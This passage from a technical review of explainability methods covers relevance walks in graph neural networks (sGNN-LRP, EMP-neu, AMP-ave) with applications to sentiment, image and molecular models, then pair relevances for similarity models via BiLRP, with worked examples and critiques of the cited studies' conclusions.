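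Their proof assumes that every column of every propagation matrix sums to 1, as it does under LRP-γ when the bias is left out of the denominator. The proof needs this only to interpret the intermediate values. The distributive law holds for any matrices, so the rule also sums walk scores correctly under LRP-ε.

The change is just as small in software. To score one walk, the earlier method used a mask that let the gradient through at a single node per layer. For a subgraph, the mask lets the gradient through at all of the subgraph's nodes, and one backward pass gives the total score of the walks within it.

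Xiong and colleagues timed this on subgraphs of five nodes, averaging three trials on 50 randomly chosen graphs from each dataset. BA-2motif contains artificial graphs of 25 nodes, Mutagenicity contains molecules, Graph-SST2 contains sentences with their grammatical links, and REDDIT-BINARY contains online discussions with 430 users on average.

| Dataset | Layers | Listing the walks (ms) | sGNN-LRP (ms) |
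|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2motif | 3 | 224 | 4.22 |
| BA-2motif | 5 | 6,070 | 6.44 |
| BA-2motif | 7 | 142,000 | 9.81 |
| Mutagenicity | 3 | 4,280 | 26.68 |
| Graph-SST2 | 3 | 316,000 | 29.94 |
| REDDIT-BINARY | 5 | failed | 195.43 |

In the seven-layer network, listing the walks took 142 seconds, while sGNN-LRP took 9.81 milliseconds, more than 14,000 times as fast. Adding two layers multiplied the listing time by 27, and adding two more multiplied it by 23, close to the factor of 5² = 25 expected for five nodes. The same extra layers increased sGNN-LRP's time by only about half. On REDDIT-BINARY, listing the walks either ran out of memory or exceeded the 360-second limit.

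The amount of computation in sGNN-LRP grows in proportion to the number of layers and the square of the number of nodes in the subgraph. Running the network itself scales the same way, so anyone who can run it can also compute the explanation.

### Counting walks that leave the subgraph

Xiong and colleagues want the network to predict almost the same thing from an important subgraph alone, and its prediction to change drastically if that subgraph is removed. The original definition captures only what the subgraph does alone, because it ignores any walk that includes a node outside it.

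Their generalised version counts every walk that visits the subgraph at least once, but multiplies its score by a discount α, between 0 and 1, for each position outside. If the subgraph is A and α is 0.5, the walk ABB has two positions outside and counts for a quarter of its score. BBB never visits A, so it counts for nothing. The scores of the two nodes in the example are then:

| α | A | B |
|---|---|---|
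| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4.75 | 6.875 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 11.5 |

Setting α = 0 gives the original definition. With α = 1, the score is the output minus the relevance of everything outside the subgraph. In this linear network, deleting the node lowers the output by exactly that amount. For example, deleting A leaves only the 4 units of BBB, so the output falls by 9.5.

The scores of separate subgraphs don't add up to the output at either extreme of α. With α = 0, the scores of A and B sum to 7.5 less than the output of 13.5 because the crossing walks are missing. With α = 1, they sum to 7.5 more than the output because each crossing walk is counted twice.

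The calculation needs two passes. The first sums over all nodes in the graph and multiplies by α at each position outside the subgraph. Its total includes walks that never visit the subgraph. All L + 1 positions of such a walk are outside, so these walks contribute αᴸ⁺¹ times the relevance of the subgraph formed by the remaining nodes. The second pass computes that relevance so that the contribution can be subtracted from the total. For A with α = 0.5, the total is 5.25 and the correction is 0.125 × 4 = 0.5, which leaves 4.75. In Xiong and colleagues' tests of node rankings, the best value of α depended on the task.

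### The highest-scoring neuron-level walks

A subgraph score is useful to someone who already has a subgraph in mind, but other users may prefer to see the strongest walks. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2023) finds them with the max-product algorithm, a standard way to find the most probable route through a Markov chain. The algorithm replaces each sum in the calculation above with a maximum.

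In the two-node example, the search again starts at the top. From A in layer 1, a walk can continue to A, for a partial score of 4, or to B, for 2. The search keeps the 4 and records A as the best next node. From B in layer 1, a walk can continue to A, for 2.5, or to B, for 5, so the search keeps the 5 and records B. A walk that starts at A in the input can score 1/2 × 4 = 2 through A or 1/5 × 5 = 1 through B. A walk that starts at B can score 1/2 × 4 = 2 through A or 4/5 × 5 = 4 through B. The best score is therefore 4, and following the recorded choices gives its walk, BBB.

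Discarding the weaker continuation is safe here because all the fractions are positive. When a is positive, the larger of ab and ac is always a times the larger of b and c. A negative a reverses the order. For example, if a = −1, b = 3 and c = −5, keeping the larger value, 3, gives −3, but the discarded −5 would have given 5.

The exact method, EMP-neu (exact max-product search for neuron-level walks), therefore searches for the walk with the highest absolute score. That score may be strongly negative, so anyone who wants the K most positive walks has to collect a longer list and remove the negative ones.

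To find the next walk on the list, EMP-neu divides all the other walks into L + 1 groups according to where they first depart from the winner. After BBB, the groups are:

- walks that start at A, the best of which is AAA with a score of 2
- walks that start at B and move to A, the best of which is BAA with 2
- the single walk BBA, also with 2

The best of these group winners is the second-best walk overall, and in this example three tie for that place. The procedure then splits the winner's group in the same way and repeats until the user has enough walks. Later walks take little computation because the best continuation from every neuron is already in memory, so each new group requires a new choice in only one layer.

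*Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* proves that the resulting list is exact and checks it against an exhaustive search on two BA-2motif graphs. The network had three layers with up to 20 neurons per node, so there were up to 312.5 million neuron-level walks. EMP-neu found the top 100 in 3.4 seconds, while the exhaustive search took more than three hours.

However, the two lists are not very informative. In one graph, all 100 walks pass through the same-numbered neuron in layer 1 and the same-numbered neuron in layer 2, and differ mainly in the nodes they visit. The first 54 have the same score to seven decimal places. In the other graph, the strongest positive walk ranks 65th, after 64 negative ones. This seems unusual, since in ten molecules from the MUTAG dataset, more than half of the top walks were positive whenever γ was at least 0.2.

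### Why the search for node-level walks is approximate

A chemist cares more about which atoms a walk visits than which neurons. Running EMP-neu and reading off the nodes can miss the highest-scoring node-level walk. Suppose one node-level walk consists of two neuron-level walks that score 3 and 0, and another consists of two that each score 2. EMP-neu finds the neuron-level walk that scores 3, which belongs to the first node-level walk, but the second has the higher total, 4 against 3.

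Searching over nodes layer by layer doesn't solve the problem either, because the best continuation upwards from a node can depend on where the walk goes below it. Suppose node J has two neurons, and a walk can continue upwards from J through node P or node Q. Going through P leaves relevances of 4 and 0 on J's neurons, and going through Q leaves 1 and 2, so P has the higher total. But if the node below J receives 10% of the first neuron's relevance and 90% of the second's, it gets 0.4 through P and 1.9 through Q, so a search that has already discarded Q will miss the better walk.

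AMP-ave (approximate max-product search by averaging) discards Q anyway. It chooses between continuations by their totals, which would be correct if all the neurons of a node divided their relevance in the same proportions. In the example, if both of J's neurons passed half their relevance to the node below, P would give that node 2 and Q would give it 1.5. Choosing by totals assumes that the columns within each block of the propagation matrix are similar. AMP-ave uses the totals only to choose the node. After each choice, it passes on every neuron's relevance separately, so the errors don't build up as long as the choices are right.

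It also keeps the signs, because a sum of absolute values over many neurons can be far from the absolute value of their sum. Negative values are rare among the totals it compares in some datasets, but not in all. With γ = 0.2, about 2% of the totals were negative and 12% positive in MUTAG (the rest were zero), while about 3% were negative and 6% positive in BA-2motif.

*Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* measures how similar the columns are by the cosine between each column and the average column of its block. A cosine of 1 means the two have exactly the same proportions. The average cosine was above 0.8 on all four datasets: BA-2motif, MUTAG, Mutagenicity and Graph-SST2. This is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, because if every column were a long list of independent random numbers between 0 and 1, its cosine with the average column would still be about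 0.87.

The direct comparison with exhaustive search is more convincing. On ten correctly classified graphs from each dataset, AMP-ave found most of the true top walks when γ was 0.2 or more, but its accuracy was poor under LRP-0, where γ is zero. This is likely because negative weights have more influence at zero, so neurons in the same node can divide their relevance in very different proportions.

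The paper treats the failure under LRP-0 as minor because people rarely use that rule to explain graph networks. But GNN-LRP needs LRP-0 (γ = 0) for the molecular model SchNet, so AMP-ave may be unreliable for that model.

There is also no theoretical guarantee of accuracy for any value of γ, as the paper acknowledges. It suggests clustering each node's neurons by the similarity of their columns and searching over the clusters. The assumption would then hold better, but the amount of computation would again grow exponentially with depth, though with a smaller base.

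AMP-ave is fast enough to make larger graphs practical. The Infection dataset simulates the spread of a disease through 1,000 people, and its network has four layers. These are the times in seconds on a laptop processor:

| | BA-2motif | Infection |
|---|---|---|
| AMP-ave, top walk | 0.003 | 0.137 |
| AMP-ave, top 25 | 0.123 | 1.217 |
| AMP-ave, top 1,000 | 2.574 | 86.006 |
| scoring every walk | 15.879 | more than 10¹¹ |

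The last figure must be an estimate, since 10¹¹ seconds is more than 3,000 years. For the same reason, nobody can check AMP-ave's list against the true ranking on Infection, so the accuracy tests cover only graphs small enough to search exhaustively.

Memory is the other constraint. The propagation matrix for one layer of a network with 1,000 nodes and 32 neurons per node contains about a billion numbers. EMP-neu has to store this matrix, but AMP-ave can work directly from the graph, the activations and the weights, which together contain about a million numbers.

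### Transformers and molecular models

These algorithms also work on networks whose input isn't a graph, with blocks of neurons in place of nodes, as long as each LRP step multiplies the relevances by a propagation matrix.

In a transformer, the architecture of most language models, the natural blocks are the tokens (words or parts of words). Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, partly through attention, which adds up information from other tokens using weights that depend on the input. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), LRP needs new rules for the multiplication by attention weights and for the normalisation layers that rescale each token's numbers. Early versions of LRP for transformers also did not redistribute relevance through the feed-forward blocks between attention steps. If a rule holds the attention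 weights fixed, they act like the entries of Λ, and a walk becomes a sequence of tokens.

In *Towards Symbolic XAI*, Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues (2024) score such walks in BERT, a transformer they use to classify sentence sentiment. They compute the total for the walks that visit every word in a chosen set and no others, using only subgraph relevances. For two words, this total is the relevance of the pair minus the relevance of each word alone, which in the two-node example is 13.5 − 2 − 4 = 7.5.

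The amount of computation now depends on the number of sets, which doubles with every extra word. *Towards Symbolic XAI* therefore considers only sets of up to four features. A 20-word sentence has 6,195 such sets, so sGNN-LRP would need 6,195 passes. That is a lot for one sentence, but far fewer than the 20¹³, or about 8 × 10¹⁶, walks a 12-layer transformer would have over the same words.

In chemistry, *Peering inside the black box* (2024) similarly sums the scores of walks in molecular models into "n-body contributions", which describe the joint effect of n atoms. Since these contributions are sums of walk scores, they could also be computed from subgraph relevances.

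The fast rule can't compute some other useful quantities. In *Analyzing Atomic Interactions in Molecules as Learned by Neural Networks*, Esders, Schnake and colleagues (2024) measure how strongly two atoms interact by adding up the absolute scores of all walks that visit both. They mention that polynomial-time methods exist for GNN-LRP, but sGNN-LRP can't compute this sum because the score of a node-level walk is already a sum over neurons, and its absolute value is not a product of one factor per layer. The fast rule would work without the absolute values, but strong positive and strong negative walks between two atoms could then cancel out, making the atoms appear not to interact.

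## What walks show about how trained networks build a prediction

In 2020, Schnake and colleagues applied GNN-LRP to three trained networks: a sentiment classifier, an image classifier and a model that predicts properties of molecules. These were the first demonstrations of walk explanations, and the networks are small or old by today's standards. The usual alternative is a heatmap, which colours each part of the input by its relevance. Walks are harder to read, so they are useful only if they show something a heatmap can't.

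### Words that change each other's meaning

The sentiment classifier is a two-layer graph convolutional network. Schnake and colleagues trained it on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains sentences from film reviews with their grammatical structure. They attributed the difference between the network's scores for positive and negative sentiment to walks, so a walk with positive relevance is evidence for a positive review. In a sentence with mixed feelings, "the best movies" contributed positively and "boring pictures" negatively.

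For comparison, they explained a bag-of-words model's prediction for the same sentence. Such a model ignores word order and grammar. It is equivalent to a graph network with no message-passing layers, so each walk contains a single word. This model counted "like" as positive even though the sentence said "didn't like", a mistake the graph network avoided. A heatmap of the graph network might also have shown that "like" was not positive, but not which other word was responsible.

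The walks also helped explain errors. The network classified a sarcastic sentence as positive, and the relevant walks stayed within short phrases such as "more entertained", so they didn't connect the words that made the sentence sarcastic. This is partly a limit of the architecture, because with two layers a walk can link at most three words. Words further apart can only be combined in the read-out, which walks don't describe.

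In another sentence, the name "Hugh Grant" counted as evidence for a positive review and "Sandra Bullock" as evidence for a negative one. A heatmap could have revealed this bias too, since it concerns single names. Walks are more useful for finding such problems across a whole dataset. Schnake and colleagues averaged the score of each word combination over the dataset and listed the most positive and most negative ones:

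| | Most positive | Most negative |
|---|---|---|
| one word | solidly, wonderfully, lewis | vulgar, gimmicky, moot |
| two words (examples) | documentary brilliant | dead weight, no more, charlie sorry |

The name "lewis" stands out among the positive words, and the researchers found it without reading individual explanations. But a few sentences can make an average high, which may be how "charlie sorry" got onto the list.

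### Where an image classifier joins the parts

VGG-16 is a convolutional network, which computes new numbers for each position in an image from the numbers at that position and its eight neighbours. The positions therefore form a graph, with each one joined to itself and those neighbours. The layers come in blocks, separated by pooling layers that shrink the grid, so a position in a later block represents a larger area of the image.

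Even one block contains a huge number of walks. With three layers and nine possible moves in each, 729 walks start at each position that isn't near the edge. Schnake and colleagues reduced the number of scores by marginalising, which here means adding up the scores of all walks that share the same first and last positions in the block. To do this, they kept the masks at the block's input and output and removed those in between. The 729 walks from a position end at only 49 positions, a 7 × 7 square, so 49 scores remain for each starting position.

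The same square makes the calculation fast, because two output positions seven steps apart share no input positions. One backward pass can therefore handle a grid of outputs spaced seven apart. Covering every output takes 49 passes, one for each placement of the grid.

They then drew one arrow from each input position to the relevance-weighted average of the output positions it contributes to. For example, if three quarters of a position's relevance stays where it is and one quarter moves two steps right, the arrow points half a step right. The average hides any split, so a position that contributes equally to the left and to the right gets no arrow, just like one whose information doesn't move.

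For a photograph of a teapot, the walks changed from block to block:

- In block 3, they picked out local edges.
- In block 4, they converged on the centres of parts such as the handle, the spout and the knob.
- In block 5, they converged on the centre of the whole teapot.

This looks like a network assembling an object from its parts. A heatmap computed at the input of block 4 shows which positions matter there, but not where their information goes next. The arrows from GNN-GI were much noisier.

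The second photograph showed an arm holding a dumbbell. Researchers already knew that image classifiers can rely on the arm to recognise a dumbbell, and a heatmap can show this by colouring both. The walks also suggested which block combines the two. In blocks 3 and 4, the arm and the dumbbell had separate sets of converging walks, and in block 5 both sets converged on a point near the wrist. Schnake and colleagues conclude that block 5 combines them into a single "dumbbell-arm" concept.

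The arrows do not establish that conclusion. They show that relevance from the arm and the dumbbell passes through the same positions, but each position has many neurons. Some might respond to the arm and others to the dumbbell, with the two combined only in the classifier above. To test this, one could cut the arm's contribution to the positions near the wrist in block 5, leave everything else unchanged, and measure the change in the dumbbell score. Schnake and colleagues did not intervene on a route in this way in any of their three case studies. Their accounts of what the networks do are interpretations of single explanations or of averages over many, and this one is based on two photographs.

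### Bonds and dipoles

The third network was SchNet, which takes as input the types of atoms in a molecule and the distances between them. Schnake and colleagues trained three-layer versions on 110,000 molecules from QM9, a database of small organic molecules. One version predicted the energy needed to break a molecule into separate atoms, with an average error of 0.015 electronvolts on molecules not used in training.

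In the predicted energy of paracetamol, the strongest walks either stayed at one atom or used a single edge, usually a chemical bond. Bonds in the carbon ring and double bonds contributed strongly to the energy, while regions with single bonds contributed negatively. Across 1,000 random molecules, the average contribution of a bond rose with its order (one for a single bond, two for a double, three for a triple). This matches chemistry, since bonds of higher order take more energy to break.

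A heatmap over atoms couldn't have shown this, because it gives each atom only one score. For a carbon atom with a single bond on one side and a double bond on the other, that score doesn't show how much each bond contributed.

Schnake and colleagues conclude that SchNet inferred bond types, which it never received as input. But it received the distances between atoms, and higher-order bonds between the same two elements are shorter. SchNet may have learned only that closer atoms are harder to separate, which would produce the same pattern without anything in the network that corresponds to a double bond.

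Another version predicted the dipole moment. In paracetamol, the contributions changed gradually from one end of the molecule to the other, following its positive and negative poles. The average over 1,000 molecules showed the same alignment. Splitting the walks in paracetamol by the number of edges they use gave more detail:

| Edges used | What the walks appeared to represent |
|---|---|
| none | properties of the atom itself, such as how strongly it attracts electrons |
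| one | the positive and negative poles, and some local dipoles |
| two | complicated contributions with no clear location |
| three | larger structures, which partly offset the one-edge walks |

A heatmap would add all four kinds together, so the total would hide the offsetting. The evidence for these roles is still thin because it comes from pictures of one molecule, and Schnake and colleagues had to rescale the scores of the two-edge and three-edge walks to make them easier to see.

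### How far apart atoms affect each other

Later studies used walks to examine neural networks used to simulate molecules. These networks predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms. A program can then use the energy to calculate the forces on the atoms and move them step by step. In a paper published in January 2025, Esders and colleagues compared SchNet with PaiNN, a newer network that also represents directions in space.

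They measured the range over which atoms affect each other. The length of a walk is the largest distance between any two atoms it visits, and the range is the length of the longest walk whose absolute score is at least a thousandth of the strongest walk's. These are the ranges in ångströms (an ångström is about the width of a small atom):

| Property predicted | SchNet | PaiNN |
|---|---|---|
| energy | 4.14 | 3.88 |
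| dipole moment | 6.34 | 4.18 |
| highest occupied orbital | 7.04 | 6.97 |
| lowest unoccupied orbital | 7.01 | 6.96 |

Chemists would expect energy to have the shortest range, because it is roughly a sum of local contributions, whereas orbital energies depend on the whole molecule. The results for the two networks agree except on the dipole moment. Esders and colleagues suggest that PaiNN may build the dipole from a local charge at each atom and so need little information from distant atoms. A heatmap can't provide this measure because it doesn't link one atom to another.

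The networks differ more sharply on nitrogen. Among atoms close enough to be bonded, pairs of nitrogen atoms interact most strongly in SchNet's energy predictions and most weakly in PaiNN's. Nobody has a true value to compare these with, so we can't determine from the walk scores whether the networks use nitrogen differently or the explanation distorts at least one of them.

Esders and colleagues also compared the walks with how well the networks worked in simulations. They trained five PaiNN networks, with one to five layers, on a peptide of 42 atoms. All five had errors well below the level chemists usually accept. They then ran 30 simulations with each network and counted a simulation as a failure if the energy left a plausible range, usually because an atom had broken away.

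| Layers | Force error (kcal/mol/Å) | Failed simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 22 of 30 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 of 30 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0 of 30 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 4 of 30 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 11 of 30 |

The one-layer and two-layer networks had the same force error, but of the two, only the one-layer network was unstable. Its walks also looked wrong, because the interaction between atoms stopped weakening beyond about 5 ångströms. In the five-layer network, interactions weakened with distance, but their strength could differ by a factor of more than 10,000 between pairs of atoms the same distance apart. Esders and colleagues suspect this variation made the five-layer network unstable.

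A second, cleaner experiment compared two three-layer networks that could both pass messages across the whole peptide. Only one had a function that gradually weakened messages with distance. Their force errors were almost equal, at 0.163 and 0.159. In the network without the function, interactions grew stronger again at long distances, and 24 of 30 simulations failed, compared with 1 of 30 for the other network.

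So walk scores can separate good networks from bad ones when the test error doesn't. It is less clear whether they could predict which new networks will fail. Esders and colleagues chose some of the settings expecting implausible results, and they looked for the five-layer network's problem after its distance pattern had failed to explain the crashes.

They also found a flaw in the networks that worked. Physical forces between distant atoms usually weaken as a power of the distance, but in the networks with two to five layers the interactions weakened exponentially, which is much faster. They attribute this to the architecture, because the number of walks between two atoms falls exponentially with distance when messages can only travel a short way in each layer.

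### From walks to physical interactions

Bonneau, Lederer and colleagues (2025), in *Peering inside the black box by learning the relevance of many-body functions*, applied GNN-LRP to coarse-grained models, which replace groups of atoms with single beads to save computation. Removing atoms makes the remaining interactions more complicated, so the effect of two beads on each other may depend on a third. The 2024 preprint, *Peering inside the black box*, explains that the analysis uses n-body contributions, here those of pairs and triplets of beads, because a single walk has no clear physical meaning.

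They trained PaiNN and another network, SO3Net, on liquid methane and on water, with one bead per molecule. In both networks, triplets contributed almost nothing in methane but a lot in water. This makes sense, since water molecules form hydrogen bonds in particular directions. (Read literally, the paper's formula for triplets also includes walks that visit only two of the three beads, so these values may contain some pair effects.)

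Bonneau and colleagues checked this result without using walks by building a simpler model that contains only pair interactions. It reproduced the structure of methane but got the angles between water molecules wrong. This is better evidence than agreement with chemical intuition, but it shows only that water needs triplet interactions, not that a particular route in the network provides them.

The preprint also separated the triplet walks that stay at a bead for at least one layer from those that always move. In water, the walks that always move made the liquid more stable and favoured angles of 50 to 60 degrees. Those that stay at a bead mostly made it less stable, probably by correcting pair interactions that were too strong. The triplet total combines these two effects.

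Walks also revealed a fault in PaiNN that did not show up in simulations, which still reproduced the structure of methane well. In rare arrangements of three methane beads, PaiNN had learned an attraction at a distance where the beads should repel each other. Bonneau and colleagues trace this fault, which SO3Net didn't have, to a shortage of such arrangements in the training data.

Their last example was NTL9, a protein fragment of 39 amino acids, each represented by one bead. The pairs of amino acids that stabilised the folded protein matched the known contacts in its helix and sheets. The protein can fold in two ways, and the pair scores showed which part was still unformed in each, which agreed with earlier simulations. A score for each amino acid would not have identified the contacts. However, the networks use a smooth function instead of the ReLU, so the scores don't add up to the predicted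 energy, and Bonneau and colleagues give them no units.

They chose well-studied systems to validate the method, and they leave new scientific discoveries to later work. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* likewise lists epidemics and software vulnerabilities as future applications.

Bonneau and colleagues also recalculated the scores after replacing the amino acid leucine at position 30 with the larger phenylalanine. The mutation weakened the whole helix and some sheet contacts that didn't involve position 30. Laboratory experiments had already shown that this position matters for the protein's stability. But a mutation changes the bead's starting values, and therefore the messages it sends in every layer, so it affects many walks at once. Testing one route would require blocking the message between two beads in a single layer and comparing the change in predicted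 energy with the scores of the walks that use that message.

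## The relevance of a pair of features in similarity models

A similarity model takes two inputs, unlike the networks so far, which take one. The inputs might be a search query and a document, or two photographs of faces, and the model outputs one number for how alike they are. In most such models, a network called an encoder turns each input separately into a list of numbers, called its embedding. The similarity is the dot product of the two embeddings, which the model computes by multiplying the two numbers at each position and adding up the products.

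Heatmaps explain similarity models poorly because they don't show which features the model matched. Suppose two photographs each show a man and a clock. A heatmap may highlight both men and both clocks, but it would look the same whether the model matched the two men with each other or each man with the clock in the other photograph. In *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to the multiplication used to compute similarity. Every product contains one number from each input, so a feature contributes only in combination with a feature of the other input.

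The natural explanation of a similarity model's output gives each pair of features, one from each input, a score called the pair relevance. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner et al., 2020) introduced BiLRP, which computes this score with layer-wise relevance propagation.

### A dot product is a sum over pairs

The simplest encoder multiplies the input by a table of weights W. Each feature has its own column in W, and the embedding is the sum of the columns, each multiplied by its feature's value. For example, if the columns are (1, 1) and (0, 1), the inputs x = (1, 2) and x′ = (3, 1) have the embeddings (1, 3) and (3, 4), so their similarity is 1 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 15.

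Multiplying out the sums turns the similarity into one term per pair of features. Each term is the dot product of the two features' columns times the two features' values:

| | x′₁ = 3 | x′₂ = 1 | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 2 × 1 × 3 = 6 | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 | 7 |
| x₂ = 2 | 1 × 2 × 3 = 6 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 | 8 |
| total | 12 | 3 | 15 |

The row and column totals are the scores that gradient × input gives the single features. They don't determine the four pair scores, since 5, 2, 7 and 1 would give the same totals. The four single-feature scores add up to 30, twice the similarity, because each product counts once for each of its two factors.

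### From second derivatives to BiLRP

For a nonlinear encoder, Eberle and colleagues start with a Taylor expansion, using the same device as the derivation for graph networks. They expand the similarity around copies of both inputs scaled down to almost zero, and they assume that the encoder is positively homogeneous, as a ReLU network without biases is. At that point both embeddings are almost zero. The first-order terms vanish too, because each contains the other input's embedding as a factor. What remains is one term per pair:

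R(i, i′) = xᵢ x′ᵢ′ · ∂²y / ∂xᵢ∂x′ᵢ′

These terms sum to the similarity y. The table of second derivatives is called the Hessian, so Eberle and colleagues call this method Hessian × Product. A pair scores highly if both features are present and the model's output depends on them jointly.

Hessian × Product is as noisy as gradient × input in deep networks, because it is computed from gradient × input scores. For each number in the embedding, gradient × input gives one list of scores for x and another for x′. Multiplying every score in one list by every score in the other gives a table (the outer product of the lists). Hessian × Product is the sum of these tables.

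In the linear example, the first embedding number is x₁ and the second is x₁ + x₂. The lists for the first number are (1, 0) and (3, 0), and those for the second are (1, 2) and (3, 1). The pair relevances then split up as follows:

| Pair | through the first number | through the second number | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x′₁ | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| x₁, x′₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂, x′₁ | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| x₂, x′₂ | 0 | 2 | 2 |

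BiLRP passes relevance down from pairs of neurons to pairs of neurons in the layer below. Let zⱼₖ be the contribution of neuron j to neuron k after the γ rule has enlarged the positive weights. The rule is

R(j, j′) = Σ ( zⱼₖ zⱼ′ₖ′ / Σ zᵢₖ zᵢ′ₖ′ ) · R(k, k′)

The outer sum runs over all pairs (k, k′) in the layer above, and the inner sum runs over all pairs (i, i′) in the layer below. At the top, a pair has relevance only if k and k′ index the same position in the two embeddings, and its relevance is then the product of their activations.

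The choice of γ matters more for pairs than for single features because errors multiply. Suppose the top neuron receives contributions of 6 and −2 from the first input, and 3 and −2 from the second. Its activations are 4 and 1, so the similarity is 4.

| Pair of contributions | γ = 0 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 3 | 18 | 7.2 |
| 6 and −2 | −12 | −2.4 |
| −2 and 3 | −6 | −1.2 |
| −2 and −2 | 4 | 0.4 |

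Both columns sum to 4, but with γ = 0 the largest score is more than four times the similarity. In the last row, two contributions that lower the neuron's activation get a positive score because the dot product multiplies them. Two features that push the embeddings in the same direction therefore make the embeddings more similar, whichever direction that is.

### Two passes per embedding number

Used directly, the rule is hopeless for large networks, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons. But the inner sum, which runs over all products of one contribution from each side, equals the product of two ordinary sums. Each fraction is therefore the product of two ordinary LRP fractions, and the whole calculation separates:

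R(i, i′) = Σₘ Rₘ(i) · Rₘ(i′)

Here Rₘ(i) is the relevance that ordinary LRP assigns to feature i when explaining the m-th number of the embedding. An embedding of h numbers requires h LRP passes for each of the two inputs, followed by the outer products. For a layer of 10,000 neurons with h = 100, this requires storing 2 million relevances instead of 100 million.

The method saves computation only if the embedding is short. For an image of 128 × 128 pixels, the last layer of VGG-16 before the classifier outputs 8,192 numbers, which would require 16,384 passes. Eberle and colleagues add a random projection layer that reduces these to 100 numbers, so 200 passes are enough. The scores then explain the projected model, whose similarities only approximate those of the original.

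They prove that BiLRP conserves the similarity in ReLU networks whose biases are all zero, and that with γ = 0 it reduces to Hessian × Product. They derive the rule from a deep Taylor argument, which a further proposition supports. It states that the relevance of a pair of neurons is the product of their activations and a factor that stays roughly constant when the activations change a little. The argument for this proposition is as informal as it was for walks, and is again weakest for neurons whose inputs nearly cancel.

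### Matching digits

Nobody knows the correct pair relevances for a typical trained network, so Eberle and colleagues built a test case with a known answer. A simple program counts the matches between two sequences of six digits. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and an embedding of 50 numbers to reproduce the count, until the mean squared error was about 0.001. The correct explanation of the network's output is then the matching digits.

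Each method's output can be summed into a 6 × 6 table that links the digits of the two sequences. Besides BiLRP, they tried three baselines:

- Saliency, the squared product of the two feature values, could not separate matching digits from others, since it ignores the network altogether.
- Curvature, the squared second derivative, was no better.
- Hessian × Product came much closer to the truth but added false negative scores.

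BiLRP with γ = 0.09 removed most of those negative scores. Averaged over many examples, its tables also had the highest cosine similarity to the ground truth, and the best value of γ was small but not zero.

The test assumes that two systems with the same outputs should have the same explanation. But the program and the network have the same outputs only on valid digit sequences, while gradients also depend on how the network responds to slightly different inputs. So some of the scores counted as false may correctly describe what this network computes. The network is also shallow, so the test provides little evidence about the noise that builds up in deep ones.

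### What makes two images similar to VGG-16

Eberle and colleagues then applied BiLRP to similarity models built on layers of VGG-16, the image classifier from the teapot example. For two photographs of birds, the eyes contributed strongly to the similarity at layer 31, the last before the classifier. Less sensibly, the model matched a horse's muzzle with a sheep's head, and in another pair of photographs that each showed a large animal, the similarity came from a small white calf in the background.

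They also looked at which layer would suit other tasks, using two collections of faces and the illustrations in the Sphaera corpus, 358 scanned astronomy textbooks from the 15th to the 17th century. At layer 31, the similarity of two faces came almost entirely from the eyes or the nose. At layer 17, it came from a broader set of features. From this they predicted that layer 31 had become too specialised for its original task to tell faces apart, and they checked the prediction by training linear classifiers on the activations of each layer. These are the accuracies on test images:

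| Dataset | Classes | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 17 | Layer 24 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFI faces | 605 | 45% | 57% | 62% | 54% | 19% |
| LFW faces | 61 | 78% | 86% | 92% | 89% | 75% |
| Sphaera illustrations | 111 | 93% | 96% | 98% | 97% | 96% |

Layer 17 was best on all three, and on UFI the accuracy at layer 31 fell to 19%. This is a good use of an explanation because it led to a prediction that could have failed. The reason for the drop is less certain, since a 64 × 64-pixel face image has only 2 × 2 positions left at layer 31, and the loss of spatial detail could produce much of this pattern.

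In a second study, Eberle and colleagues measured invariance, meaning that a model should rate an object as similar to itself after the object moves or turns. Using sports videos, they divided the average similarity of frames at most five apart by the average over all pairs of frames. This ratio rose from 2.30 at layer 5 to 4.00 at layer 31, so the top layer looked the most invariant.

BiLRP showed that some of this invariance was unrelated to movement. For a diver turning in the air, the relevance linked the parts of her body across frames. But for a footballer taking a corner kick, a sizeable part of it linked the stationary corner flag to itself. In a golf video, a small red object in the grass had the same effect. Two rotated astronomical illustrations also had a high similarity mainly because of fixed elements at the centre or the border.

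The ratio of 4.00 is therefore probably too high. We don't know by how much, because the flag and the red object come from a few selected videos. Erasing such objects and recomputing the ratio would give an estimate.

### Astronomical tables

Historians want to know which of the Sphaera textbooks share numerical tables, since this shows how knowledge spread. Labelling pairs of tables by hand would take an expert a very long time. Eberle and colleagues built a network for the task that needs few labels:

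1. A small convolutional network, trained on a few hundred labelled digits and a similar number of examples without any, marks where each digit from 0 to 9 appears on the page.
2. A fixed layer looks for bigrams, which are pairs of neighbouring digits from 00 to 99. It takes the minimum of two digit maps, one of them shifted sideways, so that the result is high only where both digits are present.
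3. Another fixed layer takes the maximum over several shifts, because the spacing of digits varies.
4. The network adds up each bigram's map over the whole page, which gives an embedding of 100 numbers.

Taking a minimum or a maximum is positively homogeneous, so BiLRP can handle these layers as well.

They compared this bigram network with layer 17 of VGG-16 on two tables with identical content. In the bigram network, BiLRP linked the correct digits, even where the same sequence appeared at different places on the page. The VGG-16 model did not distinguish between the digits, and part of its similarity score came from the tables' borders.

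Eberle and colleagues stress that a single pair of tables was enough to reach this conclusion, whereas checking the similarity scores alone would have taken far more data. This is a fair argument against VGG-16 but a weaker one for the bigram network, because one pair of matching tables can't show how often the network gives a high similarity to tables that don't match.

### Sentences

*Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (Vasileiou and Eberle, 2024) extended BiLRP to transformers that compare sentences. This version holds the attention weights and the denominators of the normalisation layers fixed, treats the smooth activation function as a gate, and uses LRP-0 everywhere else. It therefore has no γ and differs from Hessian × Product only in holding more of the network fixed.

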